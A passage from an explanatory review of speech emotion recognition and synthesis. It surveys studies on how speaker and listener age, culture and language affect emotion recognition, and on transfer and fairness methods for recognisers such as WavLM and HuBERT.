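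Existing work covers parts of the question. *Do You Hear What I Mean?* (2025) tests whether systems can follow a request for a child, teenage, adult or elderly voice, but treats age and emotion as separate tasks. *Cross-Linguistic Persona-Driven Data Synthesis for Robust Multimodal Cognitive Decline Detection* (2026) describes using IndexTTS 2 to clone older voices, but to create data for detecting cognitive decline, not to test emotion.

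Training data are a further problem for synthesised child voices. *Deep Dubbing* (2025), which describes a system for producing audiobooks, reports that existing datasets of children's speech include women imitating children. A system trained on such recordings may learn how adults perform a child's excitement or fear rather than how children express them.

Brito and Candido Junior's method would suit a test for an age gap. Their emotion vectors came from four speakers in ESD, a corpus that the BiMotion benchmark assigns to the 20-to-59 age group. Adding the same vectors to the voices of people in their seventies would show whether emotion learned from younger adults still sounds right in an older voice.

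### Who listens to the test clips?

The people who judge synthetic emotion are often young or close to the field. Liang and colleagues used 15 graduate students with relevant research backgrounds. The Luxembourgish listeners were aged 20 to 50. *EmoTra-TTS* (2026) used 21 raters, a mix of researchers and non-technical listeners. The IndexTTS team says its raters were native speakers but does not give their number or ages.

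Studies in other areas of speech research have recruited older listeners. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) reports on 654 people aged 18 to 82, and *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (2026) reports on 133 people, 91 of them aged 60 to 95. Neither study tested emotional synthesis, but both show that recruiting older listeners is feasible.

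Even young adults find emotion harder to recognise in some synthetic voices. In *A barrier or a booster?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) played Mandarin sentences to 17 people aged 22 to 41. A broadcasting student had recorded each sentence in four emotions, and the researchers made synthetic versions with AI voice conversion. For happiness, the odds of a correct answer were 7.7 times as high with the human voice as with the synthetic one. The ratio was 2.4 for anger and 1.9 for sadness, and the difference for fear was not statistically significant. The study used only one speaker and one conversion system, so other voices could give different results.

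#### Would older listeners judge differently?

Older adults are generally worse than younger ones at recognising emotion from tone in human speech, which may also affect how they hear synthetic speech. In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, Herrmann and Cui (2025) asked 58 adults aged 22 to 38 and 60 aged 54 to 79 whether sentences came from a person or a computer. The older group was worse at telling them apart, even after the researchers removed the high frequencies that many older people hear poorly, so hearing loss is an unlikely explanation. In a second experiment, people who were better at recognising emotion from tone were also better at identifying AI speech.

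An earlier study by Herrmann's team found that older adults also considered AI speech more natural than younger adults did, according to Baycrest, the Toronto institution where Herrmann works. Herrmann suggests that older people rely more on words than on intonation to judge emotion. If so, an older listener might accept a flat synthetic "I'm so sorry to hear that" as sympathetic, while a younger one would rate it lower. If the words were neutral, the older listener might miss the intended emotion. The age gap could therefore change direction depending on whether listeners rate the speech or name its emotion.

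Older listeners may also distinguish less sharply between systems. In *Identifying synthetic voices qualities for conversational agents* (2022), adolescents, young adults and middle-aged people were more selective than seniors when rating four synthetic voices. The study did not test whether participants could identify emotions.

*Developing Voices for Smart Homes* (Boye, 2007) varied the emotion of synthetic voices and had 40 people aged 27 to 76, half of them 59 or over, rate how suitable the voices were for household messages. The effect of the emotion level did not depend on the content of the message, whether or not the analysis included age. But participants judged suitability, not which emotion they heard, and the voices are almost two decades older than those of current systems.

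## Do age groups and language communities express emotion differently?

Older voices differ from younger ones in pitch, steadiness, loudness and speed, but in direct comparisons older speakers conveyed emotion about as accurately as younger ones. The evidence for differences between language communities is stronger. People recognise emotion in foreign voices far more often than they would by guessing, but usually less often than in voices from their own culture.

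### How the voice changes with age

*How does our voice change as we age?* (Rojas, Kefalianos and Vogel, 2020) reviewed 47 studies of healthy adults over 50 and combined acoustic measurements from 1,475 people. Compared with people in their sixties, those in their eighties had higher-pitched voices with more jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in the vocal cords' vibration. Listeners also heard older voices as rougher, breathier, more strained and less stable.

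Pitch changes differently with age in women and men. *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans* reports that, in a sample of people aged 18 to 93 who read aloud, women's pitch falls from about 223 Hz in their twenties to 197 Hz at 60, then stays the same. Men's pitch stays at 124 Hz until about 60, then rises to 137 Hz by 90. Each change is about two semitones, the distance from C to D on a piano.

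The evidence on steadiness is less consistent. Santos and Brasolotto, in *Vocal characteristics of men and women aged 50 years and older*, recorded 161 Brazilians holding the vowel "a". Men's average jitter rose from 0.81% in their fifties to 1.55% in their seventies, and women's did not rise steadily, but no age difference was statistically significant. *Presbylarynx Revisited*, a paper on the ageing of the voice box, warns that such findings vary with the speaker's sex, the task, the recording conditions and the software.

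Older people may also speak more quietly. *Voice and Temporal Auditory Processing in Elderly People* links voice symptoms in later life partly to weaker breath support, and mentions poor projection as a frequent complaint. But across studies, only 5% to 29% of people aged 60 or over report voice symptoms, so a weak voice is not typical of the age group.

Speech also slows with age. In *Vocal Age Disguise*, people aged 60 to 65 spoke more slowly than people aged 40 to 45. The difference may be smaller in their natural speech, because the comparison includes recordings in which they tried to sound younger or older, and the younger group sped up more when trying to sound young. When speakers pretended to be older, they slowed from 3.8 syllables per second to 3.1.

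### How a recogniser could mistake age for emotion

Several of these changes resemble signs of emotion. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) summarises an influential 1996 analysis in which sad voices were quiet and thin, and bored voices were low, quiet and slow. A calm 80-year-old who speaks softly and slowly has some of the same features. A recogniser trained mostly on younger adults has had few examples of those features without the emotion, so it might label the speaker "sad" or "bored".

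Excitement, fear and anger usually come with a higher average pitch, according to *Perception of Emotion in Conversational Speech by Younger and Older Listeners*. The rise in older men's pitch could therefore make them seem more agitated than they are, and the fall in older women's pitch could make them seem calmer. Averaging results over both sexes might hide these opposite errors.

Pitch alone is unlikely to cause errors in a good recogniser, though. Young women's voices are about ten semitones higher than young men's, and recognisers trained on both sexes already have to handle that difference. Breathiness or a weak voice seems a more likely source of error, because few speakers in the training data have either.

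A developer can remove a constant difference between speakers by measuring each feature relative to the person's usual voice:

adjusted value = (measured value − speaker's mean) ÷ speaker's standard deviation

A man whose pitch averages 137 Hz then gets a value of zero when he speaks at 137 Hz, however high that is compared with younger men. The method needs several recordings of each person, and it can mislead if those recordings do not reflect the person's usual mix of moods. If a care-home resident was sad in all of her recordings, the method would treat her sad voice as her normal one. It also cannot help if ageing changes which features signal an emotion.

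In Ogunnubi and colleagues' tests on CREMA-D, errors on neutral speech were larger for actors aged 20 to 35 than for the rest. If recognisers often mistook age for emotion, we would expect the opposite, with more errors on older people's neutral speech. Few of the other actors were over 60, however, so the tests provide little evidence about the oldest voices.

The errors ageing would cause are also hard to predict, because studies disagree about how each emotion sounds. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues conclude that the link between acoustics and emotion is still unclear after almost three decades of research.

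#### A check for faulty age comparisons

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, suggest checking fairness tests against what is known about ageing voices. Voices change little in middle age, they argue, so if a system's accuracy differs between two middle-aged groups, the test is probably at fault. Their advice is for speech transcription systems, but the reasoning also applies to speech emotion recognition.

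The review by Rojas and colleagues, cited for the claim about middle age, covers only people over 50. Women's pitch falls by about 16 Hz between 40 and 60, so their voices change somewhat. But this is little more than a semitone over 20 years, so a large accuracy gap between people in their forties and fifties would still be suspicious.

### Do older speakers convey emotion less clearly?

In *Age differences in vocal emotion perception*, Sen, Isaacowitz and Schirmer (2018) had ten younger and ten older speakers say neutral sentences in a happy, sad, angry or neutral voice. The 163 listeners, aged 19 to 34 or 60 to 85, chose the emotion they heard. In the acoustic analyses, younger and older speakers conveyed the intended emotion with similar accuracy.

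This is evidence against the idea that emotion is simply harder to detect in older voices, but it does not rule out a difference in style. Older speakers could signal anger as clearly as younger speakers do, but with a different mix of loudness, pitch and rhythm, and a recogniser trained only on younger speakers would miss some of that anger. Twenty speakers are also too few to represent everyone from healthy 60-year-olds to people in their nineties with frail voices.

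Human listeners recognised emotion better in the younger speakers' voices than in the older speakers', and this advantage was greater among younger listeners. Since the acoustic analyses were similarly accurate for both groups, part of the difficulty with older voices probably lay with the listeners. Young people may have less experience of older voices, in which case students who label older people's speech could miss emotions that the recordings contain.

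### How the listener's age matters

In Sen and colleagues' study, older listeners were worse than younger ones at recognizing emotion in speech, and most other studies have found the same. *Decline of Affective Prosody Recognition with a Positivity Bias among Older Adults* (2023), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found an overall difference of 1.21 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average older adult, aged about 69, does worse than roughly 89% of younger adults. The meta-analysis excluded studies with hearing-impaired participants. Herrmann and Cui also found a deficit when they counted only words that people had heard correctly, so poor hearing does not fully explain the difference. In Sen and colleagues' analysis, lower optimism and weaker working memory statistically accounted for the age difference they found.

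Some studies probably overstate older listeners' difficulty in recognising vocal emotion because they use only young voices. Sen and colleagues found a smaller gap between older and younger listeners when the speaker was older. Simonetti, Davis and Kim (2022), in *Older adults' emotion recognition*, also found that older adults recognised vocal emotion less accurately, but both their speakers were men in their early twenties.

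It is less clear which emotions older listeners miss. The meta-analysis found a smaller deficit for positive emotions, while Herrmann and Cui found no significant difference between positive and negative ones. In *The role of the age and gender* (Trinite, Zdanovica and colleagues, 2024), 32 people judged happy, angry and neutral recordings by professional actors. Accuracy fell with the listener's age for happy and angry voices but rose for neutral ones. Older listeners may choose "neutral" more often when unsure, which would raise their accuracy on neutral recordings and lower it on the others.

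The age gap in judging tone of voice also depends on the words spoken. In *Age-related changes in multisensory integration of emotions*, Lin, Ni and Lu (2025) played happy or sad Mandarin words in a happy or sad tone while showing a happy or sad face. Older adults scored 0.93 standard deviations lower than younger ones when judging the tone and 0.35 lower when judging the face, with no significant difference when judging the word's meaning. When tone, word and face all agreed, the age groups were about equally accurate. Older labellers might therefore do well on clips where the words and voice are both sad, but struggle when happy words are spoken in a sad voice.

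### How well do people recognise emotion in a foreign voice?

Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (*Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures*, 2001) played German actors' voices to 428 students in nine countries. The actors spoke nonsense sentences built from syllables of six European languages, such as "Hat sundig pron you venzy", so listeners couldn't infer the emotion from the meaning of the words. With five possible answers, guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

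| Listeners | Neutral | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 88% | 79% | 74% | 48% | 80% | 74% |
| Seven other Western countries | 72% | 77% | 70% | 44% | 72% | 67% |
| Indonesia | 70% | 64% | 38% | 28% | 58% | 52% |

The Germans scored 7 percentage points higher than the other Western listeners and 22 points higher than the Indonesians. After subtracting chance, the other Western listeners' performance was about 87% of the Germans', and the Indonesians' was about 59%. The Indonesian figure is close to the 61% of performance that TRILLsson-based recognisers kept on average when the language changed in Phukan and colleagues' tests, although the corpus changed in those tests too.

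Listeners in all nine countries tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two countries' error patterns averaged 0.85, and joy was the hardest emotion to recognize in every country. This suggests that people interpret voices by similar rules, even if they apply them less successfully to foreign speakers.

Part of the German advantage may come from how Scherer and colleagues chose the clips. They recorded 88 and kept the 30 that German students' ratings showed to be the clearest examples. This would have excluded a clip that sounded clearly sad to Indonesians but ambiguous to Germans. Indonesia was also the only country in the study outside Europe and North America, and its students may have been less used to such tests or understood the translated emotion words slightly differently.

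#### Is the advantage general?

Later research confirms that people tend to recognise emotions more accurately in voices from their own culture. Laukka and Elfenbein (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, combined 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised a wide range of emotions in foreign voices at rates above chance, but their advantage with voices from their own culture was larger when the two cultures' national values differed more.

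Laukka and Elfenbein discuss these results in terms of the "dialect theory" of emotion. On this view, emotional expression resembles a shared language with local accents, so a foreigner understands most of it but misses some details.

Familiarity seems to reduce the disadvantage people have in judging emotion in other groups. *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002), an earlier meta-analysis that was not limited to voices, found a smaller gap between groups that lived in the same nation, lived close together or telephoned each other more. Members of minority groups also judged majority groups better than the reverse, perhaps because they have more practice.

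### Individuals differ more than cultures

Two people from the same town can express anger very differently. van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023), in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, compared this variation with differences between cultures, using 54 hours of speech by 432 people from 24 corpora. They reduced 88 acoustic features to seven factors, including loudness, voice quality and tempo, and fitted a statistical model that gives each emotion a score. In simplified notation:

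score for an emotion = constant + sum over the seven factors of [(g + c + s + p) × factor value]

Here g is the weight that a factor has for everyone, and c, s and p adjust it for the speaker's culture (country and language combined), sex and individual style. For example, if loudness signals anger everywhere, its g for anger is large, but a negative p cancels that weight for a person who goes quiet when angry. The model predicts the emotion with the highest score.

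With only the shared weights, the model's UAR was 40.8% on seven categories. It rose to 48.6% with adjustments for culture, and to 69.8% with adjustments for sex and individuals as well. The researchers scored the model on the same recordings they fitted it to, so these figures overstate how well it would do on new speakers. In a separate test on new speakers, this type of model had a UAR of only 22.7%, against 14.3% for guessing. However, the full model also scored best on a measure that penalises unnecessary complexity.

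The shared weights and constants contributed only 20% to 25% of the model's predictions. Individual differences contributed the most for every emotion except surprise, and culture came second for most emotions. The cultural share may include differences between recording sessions, since each corpus usually came from one country and one language. The model fitted the data better when it grouped speakers by corpus than when it grouped them by culture.

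Because individuals differ this much, two corpora with only a few speakers each can sound quite different even if their languages express emotion in the same way.

Some non-verbal sounds express emotion more similarly across languages than speech does. *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* describes classifiers trained on positive emotions expressed by Dutch speakers and tested on Mandarin speakers, and the reverse. The best classifiers were about 15% accurate on speech, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing, but reached 30% to 32% on non-verbal vocalisations such as laughter. Positive emotions may be especially hard to tell apart in speech, so these results are weaker evidence about anger or sadness.

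### Testing people and models on the same languages

Human listeners can help locate the cause of a recogniser's errors. Suppose a recogniser trained on German does badly on Mandarin. If German speakers who know no Mandarin recognise the emotions easily, the recordings must contain cues that German speakers can interpret, so the problem is in the recogniser or its training. If these listeners also fail but Mandarin speakers succeed, part of the difficulty comes from the signal or the culture. If even Mandarin speakers fail, the clips are probably ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

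Han, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition: Humans vs. Self-Supervised Models*, compared six Chinese and six German listeners, none of whom knew the other group's language, with two fine-tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0, one pretrained on Mandarin and one on German. The task was to recognise anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, so chance is 25%. The table gives each model's best result.

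| | Mandarin clips | German clips |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese listeners | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| German listeners | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Model pretrained and fine-tuned on Mandarin | 93.9% | 70.7% |
| Model pretrained and fine-tuned on German | 58.5% | 98.9% |

For Mandarin speech, the problem lies mainly with the model. German listeners were 24 percentage points more accurate than the German-trained model and slightly more accurate than the Chinese listeners. The German listeners' lead over the model was largest for sad clips, of which they recognised 92% and the model 37%.

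On German speech, the Chinese-trained model scored only 3 points below the Chinese listeners, and both scored far below the German listeners. Happiness caused most of the difficulty. German listeners recognised 94% of the happy clips, Chinese listeners 38% and the Chinese-trained model 18%. The most common wrong answer from both the Chinese listeners and the model was "neutral".

All the German clips come from PAVOQUE, the corpus recorded by one actor, so the apparent cultural difference in how happiness sounds may be specific to him. The Chinese listeners may have found him, rather than Germans in general, hard to read. German listeners could also understand what he was saying. A model could still learn to recognize his happiness from examples, since the Mandarin-pretrained version reached 98.8% after fine-tuning on German clips instead of Mandarin ones.

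The models' high scores in their own languages do not show that they recognize emotion better than native speakers do. The models had trained on clips from the same corpus as the test clips, and in German on the same actor's voice, while the listeners had no such practice. The listeners also heard only 48 clips per language, fewer than the models' test sets contained.

Both the listeners and the models had difficulty with the English clips. Chinese listeners scored 63.5% and German listeners 73.6%, although both groups had studied English for years. Models fine-tuned on English scored 66% to 68%. Han and colleagues had chosen improvised clips from IEMOCAP, which are more natural than the acted Mandarin and German sentences. The type of speech is therefore a likely reason for the low scores, but the test included no native English listeners, so it cannot show how clear the clips were.

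#### An unfamiliar dialect

Han and colleagues also played Chinese and German listeners speech in the Tianjin dialect of Chinese, whose tones and melody differ from standard Mandarin's. Chinese listeners scored 67.5%, 12 points below their Mandarin result. German listeners fell from 82.6% on Mandarin to 29.2%, no better than guessing among three categories. Results for a standard language can therefore be a poor guide to how well foreign listeners recognize emotion in its dialects.

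The dialect recordings, however, were labelled as question, negation or expectation rather than by emotion. The researchers treated negation as similar to anger and expectation as similar to happiness because each pair sounds alike. German listeners may have missed how Tianjin speakers use their voices to ask or deny something, but might still have recognised real anger. The researchers did not test the models on the dialect, so it is unknown whether a recogniser trained on Mandarin would have performed as well as the Chinese listeners.

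## How much of the gap comes from training data?

If a recogniser does badly in Mandarin because it was trained only on English, training it on Mandarin should raise its scores. In tests on podcasts, training on Mandarin closed about two thirds of the gap between the two languages for arousal, but only about a third for valence. There is much less evidence about age, partly because few recordings of older people have emotion labels.

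### Adding Mandarin to an English recogniser

The most detailed test is *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* by Halmai and Gosztolya. They fine-tuned WavLM on 104 hours of English from MSP-Podcast to rate arousal, valence and dominance. They then trained the model further on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 hours of Taiwanese Mandarin from BIIC-Podcast. For comparison, they trained models on the same amounts of Mandarin without the English training, and one on 102 hours of Mandarin. They trained every version five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

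The table shows scores on 22.5 hours of Mandarin test speech. For each scale, the researchers used a separate development set to choose the best amount of added Mandarin.

| Scale | Training | Correlation | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 102 hours of Mandarin | 0.606 | 0.554 |
| Arousal | English, then 10 hours of Mandarin | 0.624 | 0.548 |
| Valence | 102 hours of Mandarin | 0.365 | 0.271 |
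| Valence | English, then 20 hours of Mandarin | 0.362 | 0.274 |
| Dominance | 102 hours of Mandarin | 0.130 | 0.087 |
| Dominance | English, then 10 hours of Mandarin | 0.183 | 0.112 |

For arousal, training on English and then adapting with 10 hours of Mandarin gave a slightly higher correlation than training on 102 hours of Mandarin alone, and about the same CCC. The difference in correlation is significant at the 1% level. With five training runs of each kind, that means every adapted recogniser had a higher correlation than every Mandarin-only one. The result therefore doesn't depend on a lucky random initialisation, though it could differ with other speakers.

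Adapted recognisers needed 20 hours of Mandarin to match the Mandarin-only recogniser on valence, and this match is less certain than the one for arousal. On the development set, one hour was enough to reach the arousal correlation of the Mandarin-only recogniser, which was trained on 102 hours, but no adapted recogniser reached its valence correlation.

Training on English first helped most when Mandarin data was scarce. With one or two hours of Mandarin, recognisers adapted from English did better than those trained on the same Mandarin clips alone, on all three scales and by both scores. A developer with two labelled hours in a new language should therefore start from an English recogniser, at least if the recordings in the two languages are as similar as they were here.

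Even the recogniser trained only on Mandarin predicted valence less well than arousal, with a correlation of 0.365 against 0.606, so poor transfer from English can't be the only reason for the low valence scores in Mandarin. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that the cause is WavLM's pretraining, which was mostly in English, but consider this very hard to verify. Their explanation fits the evidence that recognisers predict valence partly from words, since a network trained on little Mandarin speech has had little chance to learn Mandarin words.

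Unreliable labels are a less likely cause. In *Bridging Emotions Across Languages*, Goncalves, Robinson and colleagues report that the listeners who labelled BIIC-Podcast agreed slightly more on valence (0.461) than on arousal (0.418), on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

#### How much of the gap did Mandarin speech close?

Goncalves and colleagues used the same two corpora and tested recognisers in both languages. They first fine-tuned WavLM on one language, then froze it and trained a LoRA add-on, or adapter, on the other. The adapter has about 14 million parameters, 4.3% of the total. They also tried fine-tuning the whole network on both languages. The scores are CCC:

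| Training | Test speech | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.687 | 0.648 |
| English | Mandarin | 0.516 | 0.244 |
| Mandarin | Mandarin | 0.585 | 0.347 |
| English, then Mandarin adapter | Mandarin | 0.630 | 0.370 |
| Both languages, whole network | Mandarin | 0.623 | 0.405 |
| Mandarin | English | 0.431 | 0.258 |

The first two rows give the gap that an English recogniser would show between English and Mandarin speakers. The share that Mandarin training closes is:

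share closed = (score after Mandarin training − score before) ÷ (score on English − score before)

The adapter closes 67% of the gap for arousal, calculated as (0.630 − 0.516) ÷ (0.687 − 0.516), and 31% for valence. Fine-tuning the whole network closes 40% of the valence gap. With HuBERT in place of WavLM, the adapter closes 68% of the gap for arousal and 38% for valence.

These shares are rough, because CCCs from different corpora are not strictly comparable. The remaining gap could come from English pretraining, from differences in how Mandarin speakers express emotion, or from a Mandarin corpus that is harder for some other reason. Adding more labelled Mandarin speech seems unlikely to close it, since the recognisers had already been trained on almost 49,000 Mandarin clips.

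Valence should transfer worse than arousal, because English words are no help in another language, and the table's results match this prediction for English and Mandarin. On Mandarin speech, the English-trained recogniser scored 12% below the Mandarin-trained one for arousal and 30% below it for valence. On English speech, the Mandarin-trained recogniser scored 37% below the English-trained one for arousal and 60% below it for valence. Valence is also harder to recognise in Mandarin in the first place.

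The adapter left performance in English almost unchanged, at 0.686 for arousal and 0.649 for valence. Adding an English adapter to a Mandarin recogniser was less successful, lowering its valence score in Mandarin from 0.347 to 0.307. Training on about 20,000 Mandarin sentences, or roughly 42 hours, gave results comparable to training on the full set. Goncalves and colleagues did not test adapters on age groups.

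### Does it matter which language is added?

Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested this on Cantonese, using their YueMotion corpus. They fine-tuned XLSR-53, whose pretraining had included Cantonese, on 330 Cantonese clips, and then repeated the training with 15,000 clips of Mandarin, English or each. All the added clips came from ESD, so the two languages were equal in amount and similar in recording method. The scores are weighted F1 on 231 Cantonese clips:

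| Training data | Score on Cantonese |
|---|---|
| Cantonese only | 45.33 |
| Cantonese and Mandarin | 51.60 |
| Cantonese and English | 43.59 |
| All three | 47.59 |

Cahyawijaya and colleagues attribute the pattern to language distance, since Cantonese and Mandarin are both Sino-Tibetan languages. Tone is one possible mechanism. Pitch distinguishes words in both languages, so a recogniser trained on English might wrongly treat some of that pitch movement as emotion. The researchers also plotted the recogniser's internal representation of the clips. Adding either Mandarin or English extended the training data into areas where Cantonese test clips lay, but adding English also shifted the representation of sad speech away from those clips.

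The experiment is too small to settle the question. YueMotion has only 11 speakers, who recorded themselves on their own devices. With 231 test clips, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the 2-point loss from adding English could easily be chance and the 6-point gain from adding Mandarin is borderline. Judging by the numbers of clips, all 11 speakers also seem to be in both the training set and the test set. If so, the recogniser was tested on new clips of voices it had already been trained on, and its scores would probably be lower for other Cantonese speakers.

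The 15,000 Mandarin clips raised the score by only 6 points, so even if that gain is real, speech in a related language is a weak substitute for more Cantonese speech.

### Would more speech from older people close the age gap?

No study seems to have added older people's speech to the training data hour by hour, as Halmai and Gosztolya did with Mandarin. Existing corpora hardly contain enough of it for such a study. Halmai and Gosztolya's 10-hour Mandarin set has 4,873 clips, while BiMotion has 1,464 English training clips from older speakers.

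The closest evidence comes from experiments that mixed age groups in the training data. Adding younger adults' clips raised BiMotion's score for older English speakers by 12 points, but in the French study by Fournier and colleagues, mixed training gave no benefit over training on the tested group alone. Both experiments measured how younger people's speech affects recognition of older speakers' emotions, so they don't show how well a recogniser could do if trained on thousands of labelled clips of older people.

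Leaving an age group out of the training data may worsen recognition more for young speakers than for older ones. *EM2LDL* (2025) introduces a multilingual corpus whose clips can contain several emotions at once, and reports tests of recognisers trained on one age group and tested on the other. They were scored by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted mix of emotions is from the labelled one, so lower is better. A recogniser based on the base version of Whisper scored 1.16 when trained on older speakers and tested on young ones, and 0.96 the other way round. The large versions of HuBERT and WavLM did about equally well in both directions.

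The paper suggests that young people's emotional speech is more varied, or that recognisers trained on older people represent it less well. The young speakers' clips may also have been harder, as they were in the French study. Whatever the reason, the result does not fit the idea that emotion is always harder to recognise in older voices.

### Do pretrained models already contain an age bias?

A recogniser's network is pretrained on hundreds or thousands of hours of other speech before it learns from any emotion labels, and it may already have learned to treat some voices differently.

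Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*, tested whether such networks associate younger voices with pleasantness. They used 16 models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper families. For each one, they computed vectors for recordings of younger and older people reading the same English paragraph, 58 recordings per group. They then compared these with vectors for 60 clips that listeners had rated as pleasant and 60 rated as unpleasant:

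pleasantness of a recording = average similarity to the pleasant clips − average similarity to the unpleasant clips

age bias = (mean pleasantness of younger voices − mean pleasantness of older voices) ÷ standard deviation over both groups

A positive result means that younger voices are closer to the pleasant clips. It was positive for 15 of the 16 models.

To test whether this carries over into emotion recognition, Slaughter and colleagues trained recognisers on top of each model to rate valence, then had them rate the same recordings. They compared six pairs of groups, including men and women, and US and foreign accents. In 66 of the 96 combinations of model and pair (69%), the group closer to the pleasant clips also received higher valence ratings. We would expect about 48 if the two were unrelated. The figure covers all six pairs, not age alone, but averaged over the 16 models, the recognisers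 did rate younger readers as more pleasant than older ones.

If a recogniser rates every older speaker slightly too low on valence, it will more often mislabel an older person's calm voice as sad, even if it tracks changes in that person's mood accurately.

Pretraining is less clearly the cause. All the pleasant and unpleasant clips came from six actors aged 19 to 21 and were rated by ten listeners aged 19 to 28. The recognisers learned valence from the same six actors. They could have acquired the age bias during this training, because it included no examples of older people sounding happy. Using the same recordings to measure the bias and train the recognisers also makes the two results more likely to agree.

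#### What does pretraining add?

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, applied the same test to pretrained networks and to plain acoustic measurements. The age bias was 0.51 for the base version of wav2vec 2.0 and 0.52 for the base version of HuBERT, which counts as medium-sized. For four kinds of acoustic measurement, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.39. For the two that are spectrograms, which show how the energy at each frequency changes over time, older voices were closer to the pleasant clips. Pretraining therefore seems to create or strengthen the association in most cases, although the bias was nearly as large for one acoustic measurement, which involves no training.

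The researchers also found that bias tended to grow as pretraining went on. Compressing the networks reduced the age bias with every method they tried, such as removing the least important connections or training a smaller network to imitate the large one. But it also raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate for recognising speech sounds from 5.7% to between 6.6% and 21.3%. The researchers did not test emotion recognition, so we don't know whether a compressed network would judge older people's emotions more fairly.

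Bias in the pretrained network's vectors may have little effect on the finished recogniser. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues trained 96 recognisers on six corpora and compared their results for women and men. The correlation between this bias and the recogniser's gender gap ranged from −0.58 to 0.56, depending on the corpus and the test clips, with no consistent direction. They suggest that Slaughter and colleagues found a stronger link because that team trained its recognisers on only 1,800 clips, compared with at least 4,000 in *Emo-bias*.

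Differences in the emotional content of women's and men's clips predicted the gaps better. The correlation between these differences and the gaps in F1 was between 0.62 and 0.96 for every network on CREMA-D, and between 0.22 and 0.62 on the two podcast corpora. Part of this link may come from the score, since F1 depends on how common each emotion is in a group. *Emo-bias* covers only gender. A similar effect for age is plausible, for example if most of the older speakers in a corpus sound sad, but it remains untested.

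#### Where in the network does unfairness begin?

In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) examined eight pretrained models layer by layer. They attached a very simple network to each layer and trained it either to transcribe speech or to identify the speaker. Because this network is too simple to learn much bias, differences between groups should mostly reflect the information in the layer. Their main dataset has 1,038 speakers.

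Groups differed from the first layers. Errors were highest for children aged 9 to 16 and lowest for adults aged 42 and over, on both tasks. For transcription, the layers with the fewest errors overall had some of the largest differences between groups. Fine-tuning the models to transcribe speech made them more accurate but hardly changed these differences, even with a method designed to keep the later layers' output from depending on who is speaking.

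Labelled training data may therefore not easily close the gap for children's voices. The pretraining data may not be the main cause either, because the patterns were similar in models pretrained on English, on French or on 53 languages. Herron and colleagues conclude that some groups' speech in these datasets is probably inherently harder to model. The results for older adults are more reassuring, but that group starts at age 42, so they are weak evidence about people in their eighties.

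None of this tested emotion recognition, which needs different information from transcription. Fine-tuning greatly raised Qwen2-Audio's emotion scores in Amharic and Thai, so weak performance after pretraining is not always permanent.

### Methods that reduce the gaps

Researchers who can't get more recordings can use methods that change how a recogniser learns from the ones they have. They have tested most of these methods on language gaps. For age gaps in emotion recognition, they have published results for only one method, which groups speakers by the sound of their voices.

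#### Aligning speech sounds across languages

In *Speaker Style-Aware Phoneme Anchoring for Improved Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, Upadhyay, Busso and Lee (2025) used vowels shared by English and Mandarin as fixed points for transfer. For each emotion, they chose the vowels that sounded most alike in the two podcast corpora, such as "a", "i" and "u" for anger. They also grouped speakers who expressed that emotion in similar ways, regardless of language. They then trained the recogniser to give similar vectors to a vowel when similar speakers said it with the same emotion, and different vectors when the emotion differed.

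The table gives UAR for four emotions, so chance is 25%.

| Method | English → Mandarin | Mandarin → English |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several models | 53.90% | 52.86% |
| Learning from a few examples | 54.93% | 53.35% |
| Aligning vowels only (earlier method) | 58.14% | 55.49% |
| Aligning vowels and speaker styles | 59.25% | 56.54% |

The new method gained about one point over the best earlier one, which is significant only at the 10% level. Most of the benefit seems to come from aligning the vowels. When the researchers aligned vowels but not speaker styles, their system still reached 58.81% on Mandarin. They did not report a score for training on Mandarin itself, so the results don't show how much of the language gap the method closes. They also seem to have used emotion labels in both languages to choose the vowels and group the speakers, which would be a problem in a language without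 a labelled corpus.

The training method by Mi and colleagues raised UAR by more, 9 points on average, without using any speech in the test language. Most of the gain came from drawing together clips with the same emotion. Removing that part lowered average UAR from 82.3% to 76.9%, while removing the part that hides the speaker's identity lowered it only to 80.1%. Neither study compared age groups.

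#### Grouping similar voices

Few corpora record speakers' ages, so developers often can't check how many older voices are in the training data. Lin, Chou and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, tried to do without this information. They used a speaker recognition network to turn each CREMA-D clip into a vector, then sorted the clips into 16 groups of similar voices, hoping these would partly reflect age, sex and other traits that affect the voice.

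They then tried four ways of training a recogniser to treat these groups more equally. One gives clips from small groups more weight:

weight of a clip = clips with the same emotion ÷ clips with the same emotion in the same group

One method gives more weight to clips from smaller groups. If 5 of 100 angry clips come from one group, each of those 5 gets a weight of 20. Another method removes clips from larger groups until all groups have the same number. Two other methods focus on whichever group the recogniser currently performs worst on.

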